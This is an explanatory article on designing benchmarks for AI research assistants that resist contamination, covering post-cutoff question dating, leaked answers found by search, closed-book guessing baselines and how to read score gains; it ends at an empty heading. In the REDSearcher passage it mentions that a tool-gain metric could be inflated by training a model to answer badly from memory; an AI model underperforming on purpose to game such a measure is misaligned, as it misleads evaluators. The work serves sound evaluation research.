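# Designing contamination-free benchmarks for evaluating AI research assistants

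## What the benchmark has to measure and how contamination gets in

An AI research assistant is a language model with tools that investigates a question over many steps and returns an answer, a report or an analysis. The tools usually let it search, open documents and run code. According to Dammu (2026), in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, an assistant takes over much of the work that search engine users do themselves, which includes writing queries, inspecting sources, revising wrong assumptions and assembling the evidence.

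A benchmark for AI research assistants is a set of research tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. A high score should mean that an assistant is good at research, but it may also mean that the assistant already had the answers. Contamination is any exposure to test questions or answers that lets a system score points without doing the work the test is meant to measure.

### Four kinds of research task

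"Research" covers very different tasks, so a benchmark builder has to choose which ones to measure. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) needed 11 benchmarks and more than 2,400 problems to cover the range of tasks in science alone.

The narrowest job is finding one hard-to-locate fact. A typical task lists measured properties, such as a direct band gap of 3.37 eV and an exciton binding energy of 60 meV, and the assistant must name the material and the paper that reports it. There is one right answer, so checking is easy. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) calls this deep search and notes that a benchmark builder can make it harder by chaining more subquestions together.

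Writing a cited report is a different problem because there are many ways to write a good one. The subquestions have to serve one goal, and the evidence has to add up to an argument. The question also has to be narrow enough that the work can be finished and broad enough that the report is more than a checklist. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores reports on 144 such questions by breadth (how many of the major research directions a report covers) and depth (how far it follows each one). The best of the 16 agents tested reached 57% on the combined measure.

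In a data-analysis task, the assistant has to compute the answer. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gives it a biomedical question and the name of a public data source. The assistant must download the raw files, read the codebooks, merge and weight the records, choose a statistical method and report an estimate. Reading widely helps with the method, but the assistant still has to do the calculation unless somebody has already published the number.

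The largest job is a whole research project, as in the end-to-end tasks of *AstaBench*, where the assistant starts from an idea and finishes with code and a written report. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous research agent more loosely, as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and picks the next action itself within that stage. It also warns that a benchmark that scores only the end result gives the same score to an agent that reasoned properly and one that obtained the test labels.

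### When a question needs research at all

The phrase "deep research" began as a product label. Google launched a product for such queries in late 2024 and OpenAI followed in February 2025, and people mostly took the phrase to mean "writes long reports". Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, argue that length is beside the point. What matters is how many separate things the searcher has to look into, and how much thinking that takes. Their definition, which they presented in *Characterizing Deep Research* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, starts from a collection of documents *C* and an ideal human expert who does not already know the answer. A query *q* is then a deep research query if it meets two conditions:

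- Answering it requires processing a large number of information units, where a unit is roughly a paragraph (search intensity).
- Finding those units, processing them or combining them requires non-trivial reasoning (reasoning intensity).

The suggested rough thresholds are 20 units, at least 10 searches and more than ten minutes of an expert's time. "List the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024" requires too little reasoning to qualify, and "what are the properties of the material in this paper?" requires too little search.

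The full task is the triple (*q*, *A*, *C*), where *A* is a list of claims that together answer the query. Each claim can have subclaims that support it, such as the source paper. To score an assistant's list, Java and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{Prec}(A)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i} w_i\, s(A_i)\,\mathrm{Prec}(A_i)$$

Here $s(A_i)$ is 1 if claim *i* matches the correct answer and 0 if not, $\mathrm{Prec}(A_i)$ is the same calculation over its subclaims, and $w_i$ is an optional weight. Recall works the same way but divides by the number of claims in the correct answer, so omissions lower the score. Because the terms multiply, an assistant that names the right material but cites a nonexistent paper gets zero for that claim. This is deliberate, because a right answer with no valid support looks like it was recalled from memory.

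The definition depends heavily on its two starting conditions, the document collection and the expert's ignorance. Finding every Oscar-winning film that adapts a book by a woman can be a solid research task, but it's a lookup if one web page already has that exact list. Because the web changes, a builder can't certify a question as research once and for all. Its status depends on what the assistant can reach on the day of the test and what the model has already memorized.

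### The parts of a benchmark item

Each item has a question, a set of permitted sources, a hidden answer key and a scorer. One item in *BioStudyBench* concerns blood magnesium and depression in NHANES, a large US health survey. The assistant sees the question, the name of the dataset and a form for its answer. It may use approved data sites and literature dated before a cutoff. The answer key holds a published study's finding, an odds ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.03), which means no clear association. The scorer is a set of rules that compares the form with the key.

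Small choices in the scorer matter. The model GLM 5.3 calculated an odds ratio of 0.922 and wrote in its report that there was no significant association, but it entered the direction as "negative" in the form. Li and colleagues list the run among their failure cases.

Grading a report requires a more structured answer key. An expected answer signal is one specific fact, number, argument or qualification that a grader looks for in the response. A rubric turns those signals into a score through a list of weighted criteria, each checked separately. *DRBench Pro* has 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per question, and at that scale the grader is often a model grader, a language model that scores another system's answer against the key. Some keys also measure perspective coverage, which is the share of relevant positions, affected groups and aspects of the question that an answer represents adequately.

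The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and time limits and runs the scoring code. Differences between harnesses can be mistaken for differences in ability. Bragg and colleagues note that if agents search different collections, nobody can tell whether the top-scoring agent reasons better or just has a better collection to search.

A school official might ask an assistant what the randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 show about learning. (An AI tutor is a program that coaches students in conversation, and a randomised trial assigns access to it by lottery.) As a benchmark item, this is a report task. The permitted sources include the trial reports, and the answer key contains their findings and limits.

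### Answers from training

The most familiar way to spoil a benchmark item is to train the model on its answer. For much of the history of machine learning this was easy to prevent, because the benchmark's designer supplied the training set and kept the test set separate. Dammu describes how that separation broke down once developers began to train models on large parts of the public web, which is also where benchmarks, their answers and discussions of both end up.

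The obvious way to avoid contamination is to use questions newer than the model. A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contains little or nothing. A post-cutoff question is one whose answer first became public after the training cutoff of every model in the test. Meeting this condition for every model is hard because cutoffs differ. Developers give a cutoff of September 2025 for Qwen3.8 27B and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. A tutor trial from April 2026 would be too recent for Qwen's training data but might be in Claude's, so comparing the two models on it would be unfair.

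Quiz and programming benchmarks already collected fresh questions to avoid contamination, and *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a wider range of tasks. Earlier work had found that models did much worse on problems from the programming site Codeforces if the problems were published after the training cutoff. On older problems, results tracked how often a problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. *LiveBench* drew on recent maths competitions, news articles, research abstracts and datasets, and used only questions with an objectively correct answer. Its maintainers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month and to keep new ones private for a month. The suite began with 18 tasks in six categories, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, counts 21 datasets in seven.

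*LiveBench* is appropriately described in its subtitle as only "contamination-limited". Some of its first coding and maths questions dated from November 2023, and White and colleagues acknowledged that recent models had probably seen a small part of the test.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) raised a deeper objection in *AntiLeakBench*, first circulated in December 2024, that new text can contain old knowledge. For example, a maths problem in this year's exam may be a reprint. Their program therefore searches Wikidata, a public database of facts with dates, for entries whose value changed after a model's cutoff. Lionel Messi's team, for example, changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023. The program discards cases where the value later reverted, finds a Wikipedia revision that supports the new fact, and writes a question about it. Most of the models they tested did worse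 on facts from after the models' cutoffs.

This is a much stronger guarantee than a recent publication date, but it limits which tasks a benchmark can use. Wu and colleagues kept to short question answering because, in their view, nobody can reliably list all the knowledge that goes into a summary or a piece of code. The same is true of a research report. Unlike "Which team does Messi play for?", which depends on one fact, the tutor question depends on dozens, some of them years old.

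### Answers from the web during the test

Models in the original *LiveBench* and *AntiLeakBench* tests answered without searching, but research assistants search, so contamination can happen during the test as well as in training. Search-time contamination occurs when the assistant retrieves the benchmark's own questions or answers during the test. Even a model that learned nothing about a question in training can copy the answer from a dataset page, a forum thread or a paper about the benchmark. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) counts even a search result that reveals only the benchmark's name as a mild form. Dammu audited five well-known question-answering datasets and found leaks through both training data and search.

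Finding sources is part of a research assistant's job, so separating evidence from leaks takes some care. In *BioStudyBench* the assistant is supposed to derive a result from data, so the paper that reports the result is off limits. For the tutor question, a good assistant should find the trial reports, and the clear leak would be a page containing the benchmark's answer key.

A journalist's round-up that compares all the trials in one article is a harder case. The journalist didn't write it with the benchmark in mind, and in ordinary use an assistant would be right to read it. But it lets the assistant answer the tutor question without combining sources itself, just as a ready-made list does for the question about Oscar winners. An assistant that paraphrases the round-up has shown only that it can find a good article. A benchmark builder who wants to measure synthesis has to exclude such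 pages or choose a question that no single page answers.

### Answers that nobody leaked

Because new findings often resemble old ones, the assistant can do well by guessing even if the trials postdate every model's training and the harness blocks every page that reveals their results.

Li and colleagues measured how often a model can predict a study's findings from its research question alone. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the questions from 2,131 biomedical papers that first appeared between July and September 2026, after the model's cutoff, with no tools or data. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. Yet where a study had found an effect, it predicted the direction and statistical significance correctly 83% of the time, and 81% of the time when only findings it had reported no knowledge of were counted. A model's report of its own knowledge is weak evidence, but the success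 rate also stayed about level across the three months, which fits guessing better than leaked papers.

Much of the model's accuracy seems to come from predicting that there is an effect, which is usually right because most published studies find one. When a study had found no effect, the model's prediction matched the result only 16% of the time.

An assistant that predicts a study's result skips the step the test is meant to measure. This affects the score as a leak would, by giving the assistant credit for research it didn't do, but it isn't contamination, because nobody exposed the model to the test. It also isn't quite the same as practice. White and colleagues consider it fair for a model to train on one year's maths competition and sit the next year's, because the model still has to solve new problems.

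The tutor question is vulnerable to this. Drawing on the long literature on tutoring and educational software, a model with no access to any 2026 trial could write that effects varied with the setting, that students' actual use of the tutor mattered and that longer studies would help. A lenient grader might credit that answer with a fair part of the answer key, whatever the trials found.

A "post-cutoff" question can still be contaminated or easy to guess, because the label only describes a date. The basic check for guessing is a closed-book run, in which the model gets the question but no tools, search or data, to show what it can answer from memory and inference. If the model scores well, the builder needs a different question or an answer key that gives no credit for the predictable part. Blocking more websites won't help, because the model answered without search.

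## Finding and dating questions that postdate training

A benchmark builder can find post-cutoff questions, and keep track of how long they stay that way, in six steps.

1. List every model the benchmark will test, with the training cutoff its developer states.
2. Take the latest of these cutoffs and apply it to all the models, so that they face the same questions on the same terms.
3. Choose a stream of new material, such as journal papers, news reports or official investigations, and keep what appeared after that cutoff.
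4. Trace each item back to its first public appearance in any form, including preprints, working papers, press releases and trial registries.
5. Write the question and its answer from the items that still qualify.
6. Record when the question expires, which is as soon as a model with a cutoff on or after the answer's date joins the test.

Developers often give only a month for a model's training cutoff, and publishers often give only a month for an item's first appearance. It is safest to date the cutoff to the end of its month and the item to the start of its month.

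Li and colleagues started their collection of biomedical papers in July 2026 because one of their eight models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a June cutoff. The next most recent cutoff was GPT-6 Luna's, on 18 May, so leaving Claude out would have given them six more weeks of papers. Including one very new model can rule out a good part of a benchmark's material, and the builder should decide early whether the model is worth that loss.

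Questions expire individually. When a builder adds a model with a July training cutoff to the test, a question from a July paper expires, but one from a September paper is still usable. Storing a date with each question lets the builder retire the July questions and keep the rest.

### Why dates mislead

The most serious mistake is treating an old result as new, which is easy to do when relying on journal dates. Many scientists post a preprint months before the journal version comes out, and journals often put a paper online before it appears in an issue. A model may therefore have trained on the preprint of a paper whose official date is well after the model's cutoff. Li and colleagues looked for each paper's earliest appearance across preprint servers, online-first pages and print issues, and dropped 95 candidates because an earlier preprint existed.

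Li and colleagues found that some literature databases date a 2026 paper 1 January when its month and day are missing. A paper published in September then appears to date from January. During question selection, this only causes the builder to discard a usable question. The error is more harmful in the assistant's search tool, where a filter meant to block papers published after June will let the September paper through, possibly with the answer in it.

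A stated cutoff can also be imprecise. GPT-6 Astra's is given to the day, 30 April 2026, but Claude Opus 5.5's is given only as "June 2026". The cutoff also may not cover post-training, the stage after the main training run in which developers train the model on example conversations, graded answers and practice tasks. Some of this data may be newer than the stated cutoff. Li and colleagues warn that published cutoffs can't rule out this kind of exposure, and outsiders have no way to check. A builder can leave a gap of a few months between the latest cutoff and the first question, but this shortens the time during which the material is new enough to use.

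### Where to find new material

Four sources of questions show what a builder gains and gives up.

| Material | Freshness | Cost | Realism | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | Weeks old | Low | Real events, but short factual questions | Background knowledge gives the answer away |
| Chains of facts from the live web | New answer, partly old clues | High | Closer to a puzzle than to a user's request | Faulty or ambiguous questions |
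| Academic seminars | Hard to establish | Low per task | Close to what researchers ask | The work behind the talk is already public |
| Inversion of a known result | As new as the document it starts from | Manual checking | Like a specialist's search | More than one right answer |

News stories are useful sources because they are dated and usually describe something that has just happened. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) starts from Wikipedia's archive of current events. A language model turns each event summary into a search query. The search covers about 100 established news outlets, from three days before the event to eleven days after it. A check then removes unrelated articles, leaving an average of 5.3 per event. GPT-5.1 writes a question that requires information from more than one article and has a short, stable answer.

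The release has 340 test questions about events in November and December 2025. Older events go into the training and validation sets, so the test set always has the newest material. The whole release cost about $700, which makes the planned quarterly updates realistic.

Answers to questions about recent news can still be guessable. One question asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used by drug smugglers. Many leading models answered "the CIA" without searching, apparently because covert strikes abroad are typical of the CIA. News questions also test only whether an assistant can find and connect a few reports, which is just the beginning of a literature review.

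Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, wanted questions that take much longer to solve. Each of their 400 English and 400 Chinese questions describes a chain of clues that leads to a short answer. Three agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, build the questions:

- **The synthesis agent** starts from a seed, such as a person, product or event that surfaced in 2026. (The full list has about 50,000 seeds in 50 subject areas.) It searches the web, visits pages and collects evidence, at least half of which should date from 1 January 2026 or later. Then it writes a question whose final step depends on a new fact, and blurs the names, dates and places so that a single search won't find them.
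- **The filtering agent** checks each new fact against other web sources to keep out rumours. It also discards old facts that are so well known that a model would recognise the clue at once. If fewer than five pieces of evidence are left, the synthesis agent has to collect more.
- **The guidance agent** redraws the question as a graph. Each point is a thing, an attribute or a set, and each link is one of three operations: following a relation (the winners of the Turing Award), taking an overlap (winners who are women) or taking a complement (people who haven't won). Ordinary graph software can then find clues that contribute nothing and shortcuts that skip part of the chain. The guidance agent turns these findings into instructions for the next draft.

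The loop runs at least five times. It ends when the graph has five or more links, no useless clues and no shortcuts.

The questions are hard. Six people with a web browser and two hours per question solved 22% of those they tried. Claude Opus 4.8 got 46.2% of the English questions right with search and 9.0% without. Few users would ask for a fact through a chain of deliberately vague clues, so a high score is better evidence that a model searches persistently than that it is useful.

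Keeping questions fresh is more complicated in this benchmark than in the news benchmark. Wang and colleagues would have preferred to use only new facts, but there were too few to make complex questions, so they allow old clues and require a new answer. They also fixed the starting date at 1 January 2026. To include Claude Opus 5.5, which has a June cutoff, in a test, a builder would have to move that date to 1 July and run the pipeline again. Changing the date is easy, but the first run took about 40,000 GPU-hours, so Wang and colleagues plan one update a year, even though model cutoffs change more often than that.

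Questions drawn from academic seminars are closer to the ones researchers ask. For *DeepResearch Arena*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) transcribed more than 200 seminar recordings from 12 disciplines. A model picked out promising ideas, such as unsolved problems or testable hypotheses, and turned them into over 10,000 research tasks. A smaller model then compared the tasks in pairs, and Wan and colleagues used the results to rank them by Elo, the rating method used in chess. To save money, they tested assistants on only the 100 highest-ranked tasks.

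The case for treating seminar-based tasks as fresh is that seminar recordings rarely end up in training data. That may be true, but speakers often present work they have already posted as papers, and a model can learn the content from those. The tasks also have no fixed answers, so there is no answer date to compare with a model's training cutoff.

Wan and colleagues tested for leakage by giving eight models the first half of each task description and measuring how closely each model's continuation matched the real second half. The average similarity was 12.6%, and no continuation came near the 70% that would have counted as a leak. But a model had only recently written those descriptions, so other models were unlikely to have memorised them. The test shows that the wording was new, but not whether the models already knew the research that the seminars discussed.

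Problem inversion addresses a different difficulty, how to write hard questions with checkable answers. Java and colleagues used it for much of LiveDRBench, the 100-task benchmark they introduced with their definition of deep research. They start with a document and an ordinary reading question about it. For a paper on a medical treatment, the question might be who took part, what symptoms they had and which chemicals the researchers used. They then invert the question by supplying those details and asking for the study. Finally, they check by hand that only one study fits. If several do, they add details until one is left or accept the others as correct too.

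The method works for anything with a distinctive description, such as a material that can be identified from its measured properties. LiveDRBench also includes questions about flight incidents with an unusual sequence of events. Specialists do search this way, so these tasks are more natural than questions built from a chain of deliberately vague clues.

A question written by inversion is still only as new as its source document. A model trained on a 2019 crash report, for example, may recognise the incident in a new question about it. OpenAI's BrowseComp also works backwards from answers, and Wang and colleagues point out that some of its answers have since leaked into public data. Inversion can be repeated to renew a benchmark, and Java and colleagues recommend applying it to new papers and public reports as they come out.

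New research papers are probably the best starting point for a benchmark of report writing, because their results are dated, checkable and often need to be compared with other work. Unpublished papers would be fresher and real users' requests more realistic, but a benchmark builder needs someone willing to share them.

### Questions written by experts and by models

Experts know which questions matter in their field and can tell a complete answer from a plausible one, but they are slow and expensive. Java and colleagues avoided relying on expert-written questions because such sets are hard to update, and Wan and colleagues add that they tend to stay small. If a panel takes nine months to write and agree on its questions, several models may by then have training cutoffs later than the answers.

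Models can write a new set of questions in days, but they make mistakes that are easy to miss. In the news benchmark, GPT-5.1 had to derive each answer a second time from the articles, then check the question against a reworded version of the instructions. A human annotator still rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed both checks. An outside researcher who reviewed 100 of them rejected 19%.

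Part of the problem is that GPT-5.1 checked its own work, so a misreading could survive both rounds. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately because the other models they considered often failed to derive correct answers from the articles and would have rejected hard questions along with bad ones. The choice is sensible if a person reviews the result afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues compared six models on the 200 human-checked questions and on the full test set of 340, and the ranking was the same. This suggests that the remaining errors don't matter much, but the evidence is fairly weak because the full set includes the human-checked questions.

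A second right answer is harder to detect than a wrong one. Wang and colleagues had six models attempt each question three times and dropped any question where at least 15 of the 18 attempts agreed on the same "wrong" answer, since the models had probably found a valid alternative. This catches only the alternatives that models find almost every time. Their human reviewers couldn't catch the rest, because they worked from the collected evidence and didn't search the web for other answers. Even so, they found flaws in the evidence or wording of about one in eight of the 400 questions they reviewed.

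A model may also find questions it wrote itself easier to guess. DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the questions in *EvoBrowseComp*, got 6.3% of the English ones and 10.3% of the Chinese ones right without search, second only to Claude Opus 4.8 in both languages. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 0.8% and 3.5%. The numbers are small and the gap may have another cause, but benchmark builders can avoid the doubt by having a model that isn't in the test write the questions.

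A model-written question needs evidence that someone has confirmed, an answer that follows from that evidence, a search for other valid answers, and a reviewer who can reject the question. A person can review a short factual question in minutes. For a report question, such as the one about AI tutors, it makes more sense to reverse the roles and have models sift thousands of new records and look for early versions, while an expert decides what is worth asking.

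### Dating the tutor trials

The tutor question depends on three trials. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), the best-known announcement of the Sierra Leone trial, presented the results as new on Google DeepMind's website on 9 June 2026. The trial therefore looks like a borderline case for Claude Opus 5.5, whose "June 2026" cutoff could fall before or after that date.

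An undated post, Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*, also presents the results as new that day, so at least one of the two announcements wasn't the first. The title page of the technical report, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), is dated 15 May. The report may not have been downloadable that day, but the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of randomised trials, already linked to it on 26 May, two weeks before the June announcement. The results were therefore public by late May, and 15 May is the cautious date to use.

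The registry entry was online by 27 January, when the trial's status was still "ongoing". The training data for a model with a spring cutoff could therefore include what the trial was meant to test without including how it turned out, so only questions about the results can count as new.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the trial of Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, in Tennessee. The paper appears in two working-paper series, so a careless builder could count it as two studies. The copy in one series has the label "Version: August 2026". The word "Version" is a reason to look for an earlier draft, and because the experiment ran for two years, the builder should also look for talks or interim reports about the first year. If nothing turns up, the builder should use 1 August 2026 as the date.

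The paper by Liu and colleagues on AI tutoring built into courses dates from October 2026. The same rounding and search for earlier versions give it a date of 1 October.

| Trial | Date to use | GPT-6 Astra (cutoff 30 April 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (cutoff June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Sierra Leone | 15 May 2026 | After the cutoff, by 15 days | Before the cutoff |
| Khanmigo in Tennessee | 1 August 2026 | After the cutoff | After the cutoff |
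| AI tutoring built into courses | 1 October 2026 | After the cutoff | After the cutoff |

The whole question postdates GPT-6 Astra's cutoff, but 15 days is a thin margin because post-training data may be newer than the cutoff. The question can't be treated as wholly post-cutoff in a comparison with Claude Opus 5.5, because Claude may have trained on the Sierra Leone result.

The builder could drop Claude or the Sierra Leone trial, but it is less wasteful to keep both and give no model credit for that trial's result alone. Assistants may still use the trial in their reports. The answer key gives credit for findings from the two later trials and for comparisons that involve at least one of them, because nobody could have published such a comparison from the results before August. The question then works for models with stated cutoffs up to July 2026. Once a model with an August cutoff joins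 the test, the Tennessee result alone can't earn credit either, and only findings that depend on the October paper count.

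## Checking that old knowledge does not answer new questions

The tutor trials now have dates, but a model may still answer correctly without reading the results. A closed-book run, with no search, tools or data, checks for this. The builder keeps the answer format and grading the same as in the real test so the two scores are comparable.

A closed-book run is useful at two stages. While choosing questions, the builder uses it to find the ones a model can already answer. Later, the builder runs every model in the test closed-book and reports that score beside the full one. These later runs are still needed after screening because a question the screening model can't answer may be easy for another model.

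The instructions have to make the model give its best guess, because a model that is allowed to answer "I don't know" might do so even when it could have guessed well. Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Sol to answer as if it were betting on the result, and not to choose "no association" just because it was unsure.

Checking for old knowledge takes more thought when the task is open-ended. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether an agent can find earlier papers that could inspire a new one. In its closed-book run, the model sees the agent's usual query plus the new paper's title and abstract, and names up to 30 earlier papers from memory. A search engine then replaces each title with the closest real paper, even if the match is poor. The extra information and the loose matching probably both exaggerate what the model remembers, which is the safer error when the aim is to rule memory out.

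### From 404,019 records to 25 tasks

*BioStudyBench* uses closed-book runs for both purposes. Li and colleagues began with every record in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, that first became public between July and September 2026.

| Stage | Left |
|---|---|
| PubMed records | 404,019 |
| Studies of existing, obtainable data with one checkable main finding | 2,131 |
| After GPT-6 Sol's guesses and a review of each paper | 35 |
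| After scientific exclusions | 33 |
| With data that an agent can actually download | 25 |

Simple filters first removed reviews, editorials and case reports, and GPT-6 Luna sorted the rest. GPT-6 Sol then guessed the results from the research questions alone. If Sol got the direction and statistical significance right, the reviewing model could rate the paper no higher than "maybe".

Sol's success rates, 83% where a study had found an effect and 16% where it hadn't, cover 1,673 and 101 papers respectively. Its overall success rate was therefore

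$$\frac{0.83\times 1673+0.16\times 101}{1774}\approx 0.79$$

If half of the papers had reported null findings, the same two rates would have given just under 50%. A benchmark builder can therefore make guessing much less successful by including more null results. Sol did have some idea of which studies would find nothing, since it expected a significant effect in 80% of all the papers but in 61% of those with null findings.

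About 52% of Sol's numerical guesses also fell inside the paper's 95% confidence interval, which is enough to pass a numerical task in *BioStudyBench*. Wide intervals are easier to hit, so a builder who scores this way should prefer precise estimates. Sol's accuracy on positive or negative findings varied by subject. It matched 87% of those from NHANES, which researchers have mined for years, but 62% of those from studies that use genetic variants to look for causes, where the choice of variants and outcomes differs from study to study.

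### What screening costs

Removing predictable findings leaves a benchmark full of surprising ones. Li and colleagues told the reviewing model to favour null results, results that contradict earlier work and odd pairings of cause and outcome. The final 25 tasks include a genetic study of Alzheimer's disease and lichen planus (a skin condition), and a study of heart risk in Peru with a "reverse socioeconomic gradient". A high score on such tasks is good evidence that an agent analysed the data, but weaker evidence of how it would do on ordinary studies, which are most of what a user would bring to it.

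Surprising results are also more likely to be flukes. This matters little in *BioStudyBench*, where the agent analyses the same public data as the paper and is graded against the result the paper reported. It would matter more in a benchmark of literature reviews, where a good assistant might lose points for correctly doubting a surprising paper.

Using a model to screen questions also puts that model at a disadvantage in the test. Suppose models A and B can each guess the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and 25 of those questions are the same. If the builder removes the 40 that A can guess, B can still guess 15 of the remaining 60, but A can guess none. This gives B an advantage unrelated to research ability. Li and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by leaving Sol, which they used for screening, out of the main test. But they tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, which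 come from the same developer as Sol and may guess in similar ways.

Screening out questions that models can answer without the source material lowers the scores of the models used for screening, and using several models spreads that disadvantage among them. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tests memory with questions about long, computer-generated case files. Three models first tried all 1,604 questions without the files, and the 190 that at least two of them answered correctly were dropped, so no single model decided which questions stayed. But all three also appear in the published results, so each lost credit for some of its own lucky guesses. It would be better to screen only with models that are not being tested.

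Even careful screening leaves some guessable questions. Without any data, the eight models tested on *BioStudyBench* still passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks. One model's guesses are a noisy filter, and some guessable questions probably remained because Sol happened to get them wrong. The closed-book baseline therefore has to appear beside the final score.

### How to read the gain over the baseline

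Each of the eight models attempted the 25 tasks three times without data and three times with the full set of tools, including date-restricted search. The full runs allowed up to 300 turns and 90 minutes. The last two columns below are calculated from the published pass rates.

| Model | Without data | With data and tools | Gain in points | Gain as share of room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44.0 | 0.89 |
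| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 54.7 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 46.6 | 0.87 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 54.6 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 50.7 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 50.7 | 0.67 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40.0 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32.0 | 0.42 |

GLM gained 54.6 points and Astra only 44.0, so GLM seems to have made better use of the data. But Astra started at 50.7% and couldn't have gained more than 49.3 points. Dividing each gain by the room above the baseline reverses the order:

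$$\text{Astra: }\frac{94.7-50.7}{100-50.7}=0.89\qquad \text{GLM: }\frac{81.3-26.7}{100-26.7}=0.74$$

The gain in points shows how many more of these tasks a model passes when it has data and tools. The share of room left is better for comparing models that score differently without them, because it estimates, of the tasks a model couldn't guess, what fraction it worked out. The full score suits someone who only wants the right answer, whether the model guessed it or worked it out. Astra leads on that score by 13 points.

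The share may not compare the models fairly, because the tasks that Astra couldn't guess differ from those that GLM couldn't guess and may be harder. The calculation also assumes that a model with data keeps the answers it had guessed correctly. This is reasonable here because Li and colleagues found that data corrected 69–84% of each model's wrong claims and rarely overturned a right one.

With 25 tasks, only a large difference should carry much weight. The gap between GLM's gain and Astra's is eight runs out of 75. Claude's full score is one run below Astra's.

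In *REDSearcher*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the gain from tools, meaning how much they raise a system's score, is a better measure of search ability than the final score. Without tools, their search agent scored lowest of the systems compared, so this measure favors it. A developer could also increase the gain without improving search, by training a model to answer badly from memory.

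A low baseline can also exaggerate how much tools help. *AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models, with and without tools, on four-option questions about scientific papers that cite one another. Without tools, ten of the models scored below the 25% expected from random choice, which suggests that the wrong options attracted them. Part of such a model's gain with tools comes simply from no longer being drawn to those options. Three models did worse with tools than without, which a final score alone would not have shown.

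### New claims with old answers

A closed-book score is hard to interpret when there are only a few possible answers. A fact-checking system, for example, usually labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Most claims that fact-checkers take on are false, so a model can score well without any relevant knowledge by always answering "refuted".

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, instead checked whether a model could produce the evidence behind the verdict. They collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed between October and December 2025 and tested six models in three steps:

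1. The model writes a fact-checking article about the claim from memory.
2. GPT-4o-Mini extracts the separate pieces of evidence from this article and from the one a professional fact-checker wrote.
3. A program pairs up the two sets of evidence and measures how well they match.

The score for a claim is

$$s(\tilde E,E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\max_X\sum_i\sum_j f(\tilde e_i,e_j)\,X_{ij}$$

$E$ is the professional's evidence, $\tilde E$ is the model's, and $f$ gives the similarity of two pieces. $X_{ij}$ is 1 if the program pairs them and 0 if not, and each piece can have only one partner. The program picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the professional used three pieces of evidence, and the best matches from the model's article have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The score is 1.9 divided by 3, or about 0.63. Because the total is divided by the number of the professional's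 pieces, a model gains nothing by padding its article and loses points for evidence it leaves out.

He and colleagues used one measure of shared wording, with a threshold of 0.25, and two measures of shared meaning, with a threshold of 0.6. They called a claim potentially contaminated only if it passed all three. Depending on the model, 17.09% to 29.30% of the claims did.

Often the cause was that the fact-check was new but the answer had been public for years. One claim from November 2025 said that Ronald Reagan had signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat everyone. Another, from December 2025, concerned an English town that had cancelled its fireworks in 2022 for the sake of a visiting walrus. Neither was a post-cutoff question. A claim that Barron Trump was running for the Senate in 2028 is a harder case. Nobody had made it before the models' cutoffs, but a model can refute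 it from his birth year and the minimum age for senators.

The upper end of the range is less certain than the lower. The 29.30% figure is for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose cutoff is unknown, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have been trained on material from late 2025. Among the four models with stated cutoffs, GPT-4o-Mini had the highest figure, 22.97%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest figure of any model, although its cutoff is almost two years later than GPT-4o-Mini's. The method may therefore measure how a model writes as well as what it knows. On a sample of 180 claims, the two measures of meaning agreed with human judges 76% and 82% of the time.

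He and colleagues then let the six models search the web. All six did better on the potentially contaminated claims, whose evidence they could already supply, than on the rest. The scores are Macro-F1, which averages performance over the three verdicts so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Gemini-3.0-Flash had the largest gap, 11.34 points, scoring 61.22% on the potentially contaminated claims and 49.88% on the rest. It ranked first on the potentially contaminated claims, but GPT-5.2 ranked first on the others.

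Some of that gap may come from the claims themselves, because a well-documented subject is easier both to remember and to search for. The rankings are also hard to compare, since each model had its own set of contaminated claims. When He and colleagues tested every model on the same 154 claims, which no model could support from memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first with 55.93%. Only 19 of those claims were true, so a few answers could change the order.

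Benchmark builders can use the same method to match an assistant's closed-book report against an answer key. The matches show which pieces of evidence the model could already supply.

### When the assistant searches for what it already suspects

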